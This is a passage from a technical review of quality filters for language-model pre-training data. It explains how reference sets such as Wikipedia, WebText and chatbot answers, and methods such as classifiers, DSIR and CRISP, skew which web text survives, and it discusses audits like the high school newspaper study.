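# How the Choice of Reference Set Biases Quality Filters for Language Model Pre-training Data

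## How web text is scored against a reference set

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of unlabelled text, which is called pre-training, and later tune it to follow instructions. Most pre-training text comes from the web, and developers discard most of what they collect there.

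Quality filters do much of the discarding by automatically selecting which documents enter the training corpus. For many of these filters, developers choose a small collection of text they consider good, called the reference set, and keep the web pages most similar to it. Reference sets have included Wikipedia, books, news stories popular on Reddit, and chatbot answers. The resulting quality score measures similarity to the reference set, which is not necessarily quality in any other sense. Along with correct spelling and full sentences, a filter can favor the subjects the reference set covers, its tone, and the habits of the people who wrote it.

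### From crawl to corpus

The usual source of web text is Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been saving copies of web pages since 2007. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its archive at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, but this takes a lot of money and expertise, which is why so many training corpora start from Common Crawl instead, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024).

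The raw archive is unsuitable for training because it is full of menus, cookie notices, gibberish, adult sites and text repeated across hundreds of mirror sites. Unnatural language and heavy duplication can make a model worse, and useless pages waste computing time. But filtering too strictly can leave far less than the roughly 15 trillion tokens that large models now train on.

Penedo and colleagues at the company Hugging Face describe how they built FineWeb, an open English corpus, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They first extracted the readable text from each page's HTML, leaving out most of the menus. They then used a blocklist of addresses to remove adult sites, a language classifier to keep only pages that scored at least 0.65 for English, and fixed rules on matters such as length and repetition. This left about 36 trillion tokens. Deduplication, which grouped documents that were at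 least 75% alike and kept one from each group, cut that to 20 trillion, and a second batch of rules cut it to the 15 trillion that make up FineWeb. Finally, a classifier-based quality filter removed more than nine tenths of FineWeb to produce a separate corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, called FineWeb-Edu.

The earlier steps are not neutral either. When the team deduplicated all the snapshots against one another, only about a tenth of one 2013 snapshot survived, and that tenth was worse than what had gone: more advertisements, more incoherent lists of keywords. (They ended up deduplicating each snapshot separately.)

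The order of rules and classifiers is not fixed either. In *Nemotron-CC*, a corpus from the chip maker NVIDIA, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran the classifiers first and applied the rules only to pages with low scores. They had found that their conventional filters were removing 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. Because high-scoring pages skip the rules, the way the classifier was built has more effect on which pages are kept.

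### Building the classifier

"High-quality" has no settled meaning for pre-training text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) narrows it to text that people wrote and probably edited, such as Wikipedia, books, patents and journal articles. Because no one can check billions of pages by hand, developers train a classifier on examples and apply it to the rest.

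The standard example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) took their positive examples from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, an OpenAI dataset of pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. Their negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages, many of which must have been good. If a well-written page on a subject that the reference set neglects is among them, the filter is still trained to treat it as low quality.

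The classifier itself is simple, as it has to be to run over so much text. A hashing function turns a document $x$ into a long vector $\phi(x)$ of word counts. Logistic regression then fits one weight per entry, plus a constant $b$, so that the score

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\phi(x)+b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for the positive examples and near 0 for the negative ones. Words that are commoner in the reference set than in the crawl tend to get positive weights, and words that are rarer there tend to get negative ones. Nothing in this procedure bears on whether a page is true or well argued. What the score tracks is a density ratio, meaning how probable the document is under the reference set divided by how probable it is under the raw pool of crawled text.

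A cut-off then turns scores into decisions. Brown and colleagues used a random one: they kept a document if a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter $\alpha=9$ exceeded $1-s$. In the NumPy function they used, the chance that such a number exceeds $t$ is $(1+t)^{-\alpha}$, so

$$P(\text{keep}\mid s)=(2-s)^{-9}.$$

A page with a score of 1 always survives. The chance of survival falls to 42% at a score of 0.9, roughly one in 38 at 0.5, where the classifier is undecided, and one in 512 at 0. The team wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also a few unlike the reference set, and they picked $\alpha$ to match the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to WebText. Albalak and colleagues defend the randomness on the ground that no reference set contains every kind of good text, but the formula still removes nearly all pages that score 0.5 or lower.

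Filtering reduced GPT-3's crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. GPT-3 was also trained directly on the reference text, with 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and 2.9 over an enlarged WebText, but on less than half of the filtered crawl. The reference text therefore influenced GPT-3 both through the filter and as training data, and a study of the filter measures only the first influence.

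### Which reference sets developers used

The main alternative to a classifier is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given language model. CCNet, a pipeline of 2020 that many later projects adopted, uses a small model trained on Wikipedia that predicts each token from the four before it. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PP}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{i-4},\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

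and a low value means that the text is predictable to someone who has read only Wikipedia. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an open three-trillion-token corpus, describes the number as "a measure of similarity to Wikipedia text". CCNet sorts pages by it into a head, a middle and a tail, as *RedPajama* (2024) explains, and users decide how much to keep. There are no negative examples here. Albalak and colleagues warn, in discussing selection for particular subject areas, that a method which models only the target text can drift towards that text's commonest patterns.

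Classifiers stayed more popular. *The Pile* (2021), an open collection meant for training models like GPT-3, includes a filtered portion of Common Crawl. According to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), the filter was a fastText classifier trained to distinguish OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText, from unfiltered crawl. A fastText classifier is a small, fast model that works from words and short word sequences.

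*LLaMA* (2023) reports that Meta filtered web pages for its first LLaMA model with CCNet, which also relies on Wikipedia, and then with a linear classifier trained to separate pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages. The team discarded pages that the classifier did not identify as references. This classifier's standard for good writing was the sources that Wikipedia's editors trust, rather than the encyclopedia's own prose. The paper omits the details of the classifier, so the RedPajama project, which set out to rebuild the corpus, had to guess them. Its team collected 38 million web addresses from Wikipedia, crawled 300,000 of the pages, and trained a fastText model on single words. They then removed pages scoring below 0.25, which brought the result to about the size of Meta's, the only property they could match.

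*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used a different kind of reference set. Li and colleagues trained fastText on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half negative. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, which pairs instructions with chatbot answers, and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples were a random sample of web pages that had already been through text extraction, rule-based filtering and deduplication. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of documents by score. They chose this recipe because models trained on the filtered data did better on benchmarks, and they reported that human judgements of quality were of limited use in finding good training data.

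FineWeb-Edu uses written criteria instead of a literal reference set. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 pages for educational value on an additive scale from 0 to 5. A page gets its first point for containing some basic information relevant to education, even among advertisements. The third point requires coherent text that introduces ideas from a school curriculum, and the fourth goes to something like a textbook chapter, with exercises and solutions. For the fifth, the page must be free of "any non-educational or complex content". The team deliberately marked down difficulty to keep the annotator from favouring technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

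Grading all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so the team trained a cheaper model to predict the grades. An existing embedding model turns each page into a vector, and a linear regression fitted on 410,000 of the grades predicts the score from that vector. Pages with a rounded score of 3 or more are kept. On 50,000 held-out grades, the classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 82% at that threshold. Because the large model also produced the held-out grades, this figure measures how well the classifier reproduces them, not whether they are right. The grading criteria also seem to reintroduce a reference set by description, since they treat textbooks and tutorials as the standard for a good page.

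Su and colleagues combined both approaches for Nemotron-CC. They trained two classifiers using FineWeb-Edu's method and sample of pages, but with grades from two other language models, and added DCLM's classifier. Each of the three classifiers ranks all pages and divides them into 20 equal bins. A page's final score is the highest of its three bins, so a high ranking from one classifier is enough for a high score. To merge the bins into five quality levels, they continued training a partly trained model on each bin and compared the benchmark results.

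Before settling on this, they checked how far the existing filters agreed. In one Common Crawl snapshot, FineWeb-Edu's classifier, DCLM's, or both rated 11.4 million pages as high quality, but the two agreed on only 10% of them. DCLM's classifier rejected more than three quarters of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's accepted. Any two strict cut-offs will disagree near the boundary, but this is a lot of disagreement for two classifiers meant to measure the same thing. It is the simplest evidence that the choice of examples or criteria decides much of what survives filtering.

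| Corpus | What stands for good text | Compared with | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's crawl portion (2020) | WebText, Wikipedia, books | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Random draw weighted by score |
| CCNet (2020) | Wikipedia | Nothing | Lowest third or two thirds by perplexity |
| The Pile's crawl portion (2021) | OpenWebText2 | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Random draw weighted by score |
| LLaMA (2023) | Wikipedia, then pages Wikipedia cites | Random pages, in the second step | Pages classed as references |
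| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | OpenHermes 2.5, ELI5 posts | Cleaned web pages | Top 10% |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Grades from Llama 3 | Nothing | Grade 3 and above |
| Nemotron-CC (2024) | Grades from two LLMs, plus DCLM's set | Cleaned web pages, for DCLM's part | All levels, labelled, with a separate top subset |

Later models are less fully documented. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) call classifier-based filtering a cornerstone of current practice and name three model families that use it: Llama 3 and, from 2025, the multilingual EuroLLM and the small open model SmolLM3. Llama 3 and Phi-3 both relied on classifiers for educational content, but neither Meta nor Microsoft released the resulting data. Li and colleagues (2024) found that the training sets of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models were all unavailable and were described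 only coarsely, if at all. Without the reference set and the cut-off, outsiders can't rerun the filter, so they have to study open corpora and reconstructions and hope that the closed pipelines behave the same way as these do.

### Who wrote the reference sets

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) gathered what was known about who wrote the older reference sets. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but a relatively small number of people produce most of it. Its editors include more men than women, despite the Wikimedia Foundation's efforts to close the gap, and few come from rural areas. The content is similarly skewed. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents, two are figures from Christianity, and one is Queen Victoria, the only woman.

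Reddit users chose the pages in WebText by posting links and voting on them. In 2016, those users were 71% male and 59% aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. These figures are a decade old, but they date from close to when WebText was compiled. The writing itself comes largely from newsrooms. OpenAI never released WebText, so Gururangan and colleagues examined an open replica, OpenWebText, and found that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supply 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* lead with 1.5% each, followed by the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters. In 2018, members of racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of US newsroom staff.

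The 1% of domains behind the 75% figure still amounts to about 3,100 websites, and the ten largest together provide only about 11% of the documents. Web traffic and publishing are concentrated everywhere, so without the same count for the raw crawl, one can't tell how much of the concentration is due to Reddit. The list of names is better evidence, and it shows a set dominated by edited, formal, mostly British and American prose.

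Less is known about the books. GPT-3's developers did not identify the source of their book data. Books3, the collection in the Pile, seems to come from a file-sharing archive of copyrighted e-books. In a preliminary look at the collection, Gururangan and colleagues found mostly American and British authors, many of whom wrote romance, mysteries and children's stories.

The newer reference sets are only partly free of this history. DCLM's ELI5 posts again depend on Reddit users, who wrote these posts as well as voting on them. OpenHermes replaces human authors with a chatbot whose style partly reflects its own training data.

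None of this proves that a filter favours the same kinds of people. A classifier scores only the text, so the authors' traits can carry over to the filtered corpus only if they affect the wording. Researchers can audit this directly by running a filter over text whose authors' circumstances they know.

### Skew, noise and the raw pool

Skew, as used here, is a difference between the make-up of the filtered corpus and that of the raw pool, in topic, format, style, authorship or viewpoint. It depends on keep rates, the shares of pages that survive. If a group of pages $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the pool, and the filter keeps a fraction $r_g$ of that group and $r$ of all pages, the group's share of the corpus is

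$$p_g' = p_g\,\frac{r_g}{r}.$$

Suppose recipe pages are 4% of the pool and the filter keeps 5% of them, compared with 10% of all pages. Recipe pages then make up 2% of the filtered corpus. A low keep rate harms the balance of the corpus only if it is lower for some groups than for others.

That calculation cannot show whether a filter disfavours a topic or just removes more noise from it. If half of those recipe pages were keyword spam and no other topic had any, a filter that removed the spam and kept a tenth of all readable pages would also roughly halve the share of recipes, with no bias against cooking. Distinguishing the two requires comparing only readable pages, or holding the content fixed and varying a single trait. Even then, what counts as noise is partly a matter of judgement. Gibberish clearly does, but a forum full of hate speech is readable human writing, so removing it is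 a skew by the definition above, though one that most developers want.

The pool is also a biased baseline. Common Crawl leaves out pages whose owners ask not to be copied, and people who write little online are barely represented. *AboutMe* (2024) studied English-language websites using the pages where site owners describe themselves. Organisations ran most of the sites, a large proportion had ties to places in the United States, and the individual owners worked mostly in creative and media occupations. In FineWeb, before any educational filter, Penedo and colleagues found "man" far more often than "woman", and "christian" far more often than the name of any other religion they looked for.

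A measured skew is therefore relative to the pool being filtered. A filter that kept the same share of pages from every group would show no skew, but the corpus would retain all the web's imbalances. One that removed a larger share of American pages than of others would show a clear skew, yet might leave a corpus that represents the world's English speakers better than the pool did. The baseline also varies between studies. DCLM's classifier, for instance, is applied only to pages that remain after rule-based filtering and deduplication. If those steps skew the pool in the same direction as the classifier, comparing the final corpus with that pool will understate how much the corpus differs from the original crawl.

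## What importance resampling selects

A strict cut-off keeps only the pages with the highest density ratios. Importance resampling instead draws pages at random, with probability proportional to their density ratios, so that the selection as a whole should match the make-up of the reference set. A page with a density ratio of 6 is six times as likely to be drawn as a page with a ratio of 1.

Statisticians have used importance resampling since the 1980s, but it is hard to apply to text because nearly every document is unique, so counting can't show how often a document occurs in either collection. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called DSIR, which reduces each document to word counts and estimates the ratio between the two collections from those.

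### From words to weights

DSIR starts by listing a document's words and its pairs of adjacent words. The sentence "Alice is eating" gives five entries: "Alice", "is", "eating", "Alice is" and "is eating". A hash function then assigns each entry to one of 10,000 numbered buckets in a fixed but arbitrary way. In Xie and colleagues' illustration, the five entries land in buckets 1, 3, 3, 2 and 0. The sentence becomes a row of counts that starts 1, 1, 1, 2 and is zero everywhere else. Because "is" and "eating" share a bucket, they are counted as the same entry. Collisions like this are common with so few buckets, and the team accepted the noise in return for speed.

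The next step is to count what share of all entries falls into each bucket, once for the reference set ($f_j^{\mathrm{ref}}$ for bucket $j$) and once for a sample of the pool ($f_j^{\mathrm{pool}}$). If a document has $z_j$ entries in bucket $j$, its weight is

$$W(x)=\prod_{j}\left(\frac{f_j^{\mathrm{ref}}}{f_j^{\mathrm{pool}}}\right)^{z_j}.$$

Each occurrence of an entry doubles the weight $W$ if its bucket is twice as frequent in the reference set as in the raw data, and halves it if the bucket is half as frequent. The logarithm of $W$ is therefore a weighted sum of word counts. GPT-3's classifier, a logistic regression, also computed such a sum before turning it into a score. DSIR calculates the weight for each bucket separately from its counts, while logistic regression fits all the weights together.

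Finally, DSIR draws the desired number of documents without replacement, with probability proportional to $W$ at each draw. The program does this in an equivalent way, by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each document's $\log W$ and keeping the documents with the highest totals. Selecting 100 million documents from the Pile took 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores.

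### Copying the proportions

Suppose news makes up 10% of the pool and 60% of the reference set, while blogs make up 25% of the pool and 10% of the reference set. If resampling selects 10% of the pool in the reference set's proportions, it keeps 60% of the news (6 of 10 percentage points) and 4% of the blogs (1 of 25). A strict cut-off on the density ratio would keep no blogs, because news has a much higher ratio and could fill the whole selection. Resampling keeps some blogs, but it still cuts their share of the text from 25% to 10%.

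Importance resampling can match the reference set's proportions only while the pool has enough pages of each kind. News makes up 10% of the pool, so a selection that is 60% news can't exceed 16.7% of the pool. At a keep rate of 30%, the selection would be only one third news even if it included every news page. A developer who wants more text therefore has to accept a looser match or repeat pages.

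Even before a type runs out, a draw without replacement falls a little short, because each news page taken leaves fewer for later draws. Xie and colleagues simulated this by selecting ten coin flips to resemble those of a fair coin from a pool that was 90% heads. The selection split 44% to 56% on average with a pool of 100 flips, 47% to 53% with 200, and evenly with 500. Taking the ten flips with the highest weights gave ten tails every time.

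The proof that the selection converges on the reference distribution also assumes that the weights are right, up to a constant factor. For real text, the weights are only rough estimates. DSIR treats every entry as independent evidence, but a page that mentions a goalkeeper will probably mention a penalty as well, and DSIR counts both in full. These errors multiply across the page. A 100-word page has 199 entries, and if each were 10% more common in the reference set, the page's weight would be about 170 million. The logarithm of that weight is 19, while the Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3. When weights differ this much, the random draw behaves much like a cut-off, and DSIR may not achieve the proportions in the invented example.

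### Why subject and register move together

Bucket frequencies reflect everything that affects word choice, including subject ("enzyme", "midfielder") and register, or level of formality ("whom", "gonna"). DSIR combines all of these into one weight per page, and it has no setting for matching the reference set's formality without also matching its subjects. Suppose "tablespoon" is one-fifth as common in the reference set as in the pool, and "whom" is one and a half times as common. Each "tablespoon" then divides a page's weight by five, and the page would need four uses of "whom" to make up for it. A carefully edited recipe can therefore get a lower weight than a mediocre article about a senator.

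DSIR compares texts only by their counts of words and word pairs, but these counts reveal much about subject matter. Xie and colleagues used DSIR to select text from the Pile for eight reference sets. With biomedical reference sets, most of the selected text came from the Pile's two collections of medical papers and abstracts. With news, most came from web pages. DSIR had no labels identifying these sources.

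Importance resampling matches the reference set's subjects as readily as its grammar. This is useful for building a medical model, but more troublesome when the reference set is meant to represent good writing in general.

### Closeness to the reference set and test scores

To measure how close a selection comes to a reference set, the team used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

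$$\mathrm{KL}(f^{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,f)=\sum_j f_j^{\mathrm{ref}}\log\frac{f_j^{\mathrm{ref}}}{f_j}.$$

KL reduction is how much smaller this divergence is for the selected text than for a random sample of the pool:

$$\mathrm{KL}(f^{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,f^{\mathrm{random}})-\mathrm{KL}(f^{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,f^{\mathrm{selected}}).$$

When the team used several reference sets, they averaged the result over them. The calculation needs only word counts, so anyone can do it before training a model.

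They tested it by further training RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on selected text and then fine-tuning it on eight classification datasets covering computer science papers, biomedicine, news and reviews. Each dataset's unlabelled texts served as the reference set. Across eight ways of selecting the training text, including expert curation, average KL reduction correlated with average F1 at $r=0.82$. DSIR had the highest average on both measures, with an F1 of 83.8, compared with 83.5 for expert curation and 82.6 for random selection.

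The correlation is high, but it is based on eight data points, and all the averages lie within 1.6 points of one another. By the usual approximation, a true correlation anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.97 would fit the data. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. They trained models of up to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on different corpora and compared each corpus's word frequencies with those of each benchmark. For their largest model, ranking three corpora by how close their word frequencies were to a benchmark's gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy, on all eight benchmarks they plotted. FineWeb-Edu was closest to the science exams and did best on them, while C4, an older and less selective web corpus, was closest to two tests of everyday situations and did best on those.

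Closer word frequencies did not go with higher scores in grammar and arithmetic. On a grammar test, the model trained on the corpus with the closest word frequencies scored 61%, while the models trained on the other two corpora scored over 80%. Matching vocabulary therefore helps with some benchmarks but does not improve everything a model learns from text.

Xie and colleagues also tested mismatched reference sets. They took the text selected for each of the eight datasets and tested the resulting models on all the others. Using the worst-matched reference set instead of the matching one lowered F1 by 6% on average. The largest drop was 30%, on HyperPartisan, a dataset of news articles labelled for extreme political bias. HyperPartisan scores varied by several points between runs even with the matching text, and picking the worst of eight results somewhat exaggerates the drops. But the general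 pattern is plausible, because reference sets from the same field as the test gave an average F1 of 82.9, and those from other fields 81.2.

Text selected to match computer science papers transferred well to other fields, while text selected to match reviews transferred badly. The computer science selections may have transferred well because they drew on the widest range of sources.

### Wikipedia and books as the target

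The experiment closest to ordinary quality filtering followed GPT-3 in using Wikipedia and books as the reference set. Xie and colleagues selected text from the Pile and used it to train a model the size of BERT-base from scratch. The model learns to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. They took 96% of the text from sources other than Wikipedia and books to avoid retrieving the reference material itself.

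They then compared 20 random fragments from each selection. The random sample was full of code and formulas, and GPT-3's classification method still selected some. The team judged DSIR's selection to be the most formal. Its fragments mention state officials, lawyers, a scheduled programme, a college basketball coach and ship rats. Twenty fragments are too few to measure topics, but these read like news and biography, a change in subject as well as tone.

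On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the DSIR model averaged 82.3, compared with 80.3 for random selection and 79.9 for GPT-3's method. Keeping the pages with the highest DSIR weights, without the random draw, gave 81.4. About three quarters of DSIR's gain over random selection came from two of the eight tests, one on whether a sentence follows from another and one on grammatical acceptability.

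The comparison was also slightly uneven, because DSIR and the classifier chose from text that had already passed rules on length and repetition, which removed 48% of the pool, while the random sample came from the unfiltered Pile. The rules alone probably don't explain DSIR's gain, since the classifier had the same advantage and did slightly worse than random selection. The team suspected that the classifier did poorly because the Pile's web pages had already been through a similar filter.

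Xie and colleagues called the use of formal text as a stand-in for quality "just a heuristic" and warned that "DSIR could amplify biases present in the target examples". They added that a developer could use the same property to collect more text about under-represented groups. They tested neither possibility, so their results cover benchmark scores and formality but don't show whose writing DSIR removes.

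### Later tests

These results all come from small models in 2023, and later results are mixed. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (Gu, Chen and Li, 2025) repeated the general-domain test on a smaller scale, with Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg books as the reference set. DSIR beat random selection on all six GLUE tasks tested. Its lead was under half a point on three of them, and on the grammar task it was about as large as the variation between runs.

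Fan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting Dimensional Collapse in LLM Pre-Training Data via Diversified File Selection*, found the opposite using Wikipedia and books as the reference set. They trained language models with 120 million to 1.1 billion parameters on 1.5% of the files in a large mixed corpus. At every model size and training length tested, models trained on files selected by DSIR had lower average scores than models trained on randomly selected files. After 50 billion tokens, the largest model averaged 41.8 with DSIR and 42.9 with random selection. DSIR lowered its scores most on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model chooses the continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA, which tests knowledge of practical tasks with physical objects. It raised the model's score on a set of elementary science questions. This is roughly what one would expect from a reference set with many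 facts and few household instructions.

Fan and colleagues attribute the lower benchmark averages to a loss of variety. They converted the 500 highest-scoring texts into vectors and found them clustered in a narrow band, with a few directions accounting for most of the differences between them. These were the top scorers rather than a random sample of the selection, so the training text was probably less uniform than these 500 texts. The benchmark results do not depend on this analysis.

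Some researchers instead used benchmark questions as the reference set. Chang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Target-Aware Language Modeling via Granular Data Sampling*, selected 1% of a web corpus to match eight benchmarks at once, and resampling with word counts beat random selection by 0.7 to 2.8 points on average. The gains were uneven. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 11 points on HellaSwag and lost 5 on easy science questions. When they matched a single benchmark, scores on others fell, and they describe DSIR as "easily biased towards target data distribution". (They reduced the problem by counting fragments of words and longer phrases as well.)

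Kim and colleagues ran a larger test, training models of 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens selected from DCLM's corpus or FineWeb-Edu. They used DSIR to select text resembling seven benchmarks. This raised scores on those benchmarks by about a point for the smaller model and not at all for the larger one. On four other benchmarks, models trained on DSIR's selections scored 1.5 to 2.8 points below those trained on random selections in every setting. Kim and colleagues also point out that two of the seven benchmarks supplied most of the words in the combined reference set. The source that contributes the most text to a mixed reference set has the most influence on the selection, whether or not the developer intended it.

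DSIR did poorly partly because it favours short documents. The logarithm of the weight adds up one term per entry, and for typical pool text those terms are negative on average, so longer documents get lower scores. Kim and colleagues had to select about 300 million documents from DCLM's corpus to reach 70 billion tokens, or roughly 230 tokens each. The 2023 experiments largely avoided this problem because Xie and colleagues had cut all their text into chunks of 128 words. Averaging the terms instead of adding them recovered most of the missing gains on the seven target benchmarks. Results on the other four stayed below those of random selection, so specialising does seem to hurt performance outside the target tasks.

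DSIR remains a common baseline. *Aligning the Query Space*, a 2026 paper on a newer selection method, reports that DSIR averaged only slightly lower than the new method, at 0.427 against 0.429, for a model of about a billion parameters.

### Resampling by cluster

Resampling can also use groups of similar texts instead of word counts, which comes closer to the invented example. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, CRISP. An existing model turns each passage in the pool into a vector that reflects its meaning, and an algorithm groups nearby vectors into clusters, usually about 260,000. CRISP then counts how many of the reference set's passages fall into each cluster. To assemble the training data, it repeatedly picks a cluster at random, with probability equal to that cluster's share of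 the reference set, and takes a random pool passage from it.

CRISP assumes that pool text and reference text within a cluster are interchangeable. It matches the reference set's cluster proportions, so the selected data copies the reference set's mix of whatever the vectors distinguish, presumably mainly subject. If formal and informal pages on one subject share a cluster, CRISP samples them in the pool's proportions. With fewer, larger clusters, the selected data keeps more of the pool's own mix.

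A cluster can also have too few passages, as happened with news. CRISP allows repeats, so the selection keeps its proportions but the model trains on some passages more than once. When Grangier and colleagues shrank the pool to 120 billion tokens, the same size as the training run, passages repeated 22.5 times on average and the benefit disappeared.

With enough text, CRISP was very effective at specialising models. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on data selected to match a set of science exams scored 71% on the easy questions, compared with 58% without selection. The same kind of model scored only 42% on those questions when the data was selected to match maths and programming problems. CRISP also beat classifier filtering when the reference set was the test task itself.

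That advantage does not carry over to ordinary quality filtering. *The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) compared CRISP with a classifier filter, using the same reference sets for both. Models trained on CRISP's selections predicted the reference text better. When that text was ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that also served as the benchmark, they answered more of the questions correctly too. But when it was OpenOrca, a large curated collection of chatbot answers, models trained on the classifier's selections did better on the benchmark.

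Nait Saada and colleagues attribute this to what each method selects when the reference set is mixed. Some of OpenOrca resembles ordinary web pages, and resampling selects similar text in the same proportion. The classifier gives such text low scores and favors the text least like the web, which suited the benchmark better in this case. A developer choosing by benchmark score would therefore pick the classifier, even though its selection can differ more from the pool than the reference set does. In the invented example, the developer would get a corpus with no blogs instead of one with 10% blogs.

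## Audits of whose writing the filters keep

Web crawls rarely record who wrote a page, so it is hard to check whether a filter keeps more writing from some groups than from others. One team got around this by using school newspapers, because researchers can learn a lot about the community a school serves from its address. Another team used websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page.

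### High school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues chose US high school newspapers because the genre is much the same across the country while the communities differ widely. Many schools publish through the same website template, which makes their papers easy to collect. The team downloaded 1.95 million articles from 2,483 schools, then kept only high school articles from 2010 to 2019 in papers with at least 100 articles. That left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools. They matched each school to its ZIP code and county and added census data on home values, education levels and rural population.

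They then rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description. The positive examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and Books3, and the negative examples were 240 million words from a 2019 crawl. On new text, the rebuilt filter correctly told reference text from crawl text 92% of the time.

School articles scored lower than professional news, as expected with a reference set full of professional news. Scores varied widely, even between readable articles. An interview with a graduating student, who advised younger pupils to drink coffee and "turn in your dang work", scored 0.001, while a report on Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99.

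The team fitted a regression to 10,000 opinion pieces to see how an article's topics, pronouns and length related to its score. On a scale of 0 to 100, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one entirely about food. Compared with food, sport scored 25 points higher, music 11 and films 6, while holidays and clothes scored 6 points lower. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and each doubling of an article's length raised it by 9. On these estimates, a restaurant review would need about 6,000 words to score as well as a 400-word piece on the election.

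The pronoun effect remains after the regression accounts for topic, so some of the filter's skew concerns style. But the subject matters far more.

For the demographic analysis, the team averaged the scores of each school's articles. Schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas had higher averages, as did schools in Democratic-leaning counties. These features tend to occur together, so the team used a regression over 968 schools to separate them. The table shows the estimated change in a school's average score, in points, for the main model and two alternatives in the paper's appendix.

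| Feature | Main model | Adding students' race | Adding Republican vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 | −7.3 | −2.1 (not significant) |
| All adults have degrees instead of none | +5.9 | +4.9 | +6.7 |
| Home values double | +1.0 | +0.7 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Number of students doubles | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private school | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
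| All votes Republican in 2016 instead of none | | | −11.4 |
| Variance explained | 14% | 15% | 16% |

Each effect is modest. The main model predicts that a school of 2,000 students in an entirely urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000, would average about 12 points higher than a school of 500 in an entirely rural county, where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $150,000. That difference is roughly a third of the gap between an article on the election and one on food. The model also explains only 14% of the variance between schools' average scores.

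The evidence for an effect of wealth is the weakest. The effect of home values is barely significant in the main model and disappears in both alternatives, whereas the effects of education and school size persist in all three. Public schools also score higher than private ones, which a simple preference for money would not explain. Summaries tend to omit this distinction. For example, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites the study for the claim that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText tend to favour text from "wealthy, educated, urban areas".

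The regression also cannot separate a rural skew in the filter from a political one, because rural counties and Republican counties are too often the same in these data. Once the model includes the Republican vote share, the rural effect falls by more than two thirds and is no longer significant. Gururangan and colleagues left the vote share out of their main model because they found wealth and geography more plausible influences on students' writing than parents' politics. That judgement is reasonable, but they made it in advance. Adding students' race to the model changed the results less. The shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect, while a higher share of Asian students was associated with higher scores, perhaps because it is also associated with higher home values.

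A larger gap is that the school regression leaves out the articles' subjects and lengths. If small rural papers print more short announcements and fewer long pieces on national politics, their average scores will be lower even if the filter treats rural and urban students' election articles the same. The study therefore shows that more of the urban students' output resembles the reference set, but not whether this is due to how they write or to what their papers cover.

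The study also reports average scores instead of keep rates, and GPT-3's random cut-off can magnify small differences in score. Under that rule, an article that scores 0.40 has a 1.5% chance of being kept, and one that scores 0.525 has a 3% chance. A gap of 12 points in that range would double a school's share of the corpus. The true effect depends on how each school's scores are spread around the average, especially at the top, where most of the kept articles are.

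### Reliable news, graded essays and prize-winning books

School articles from better-educated areas may score higher simply because students there write better articles. Gururangan and colleagues could not grade 910,000 articles by hand, so they checked whether the filter's scores followed human judgements of quality in three other kinds of text.

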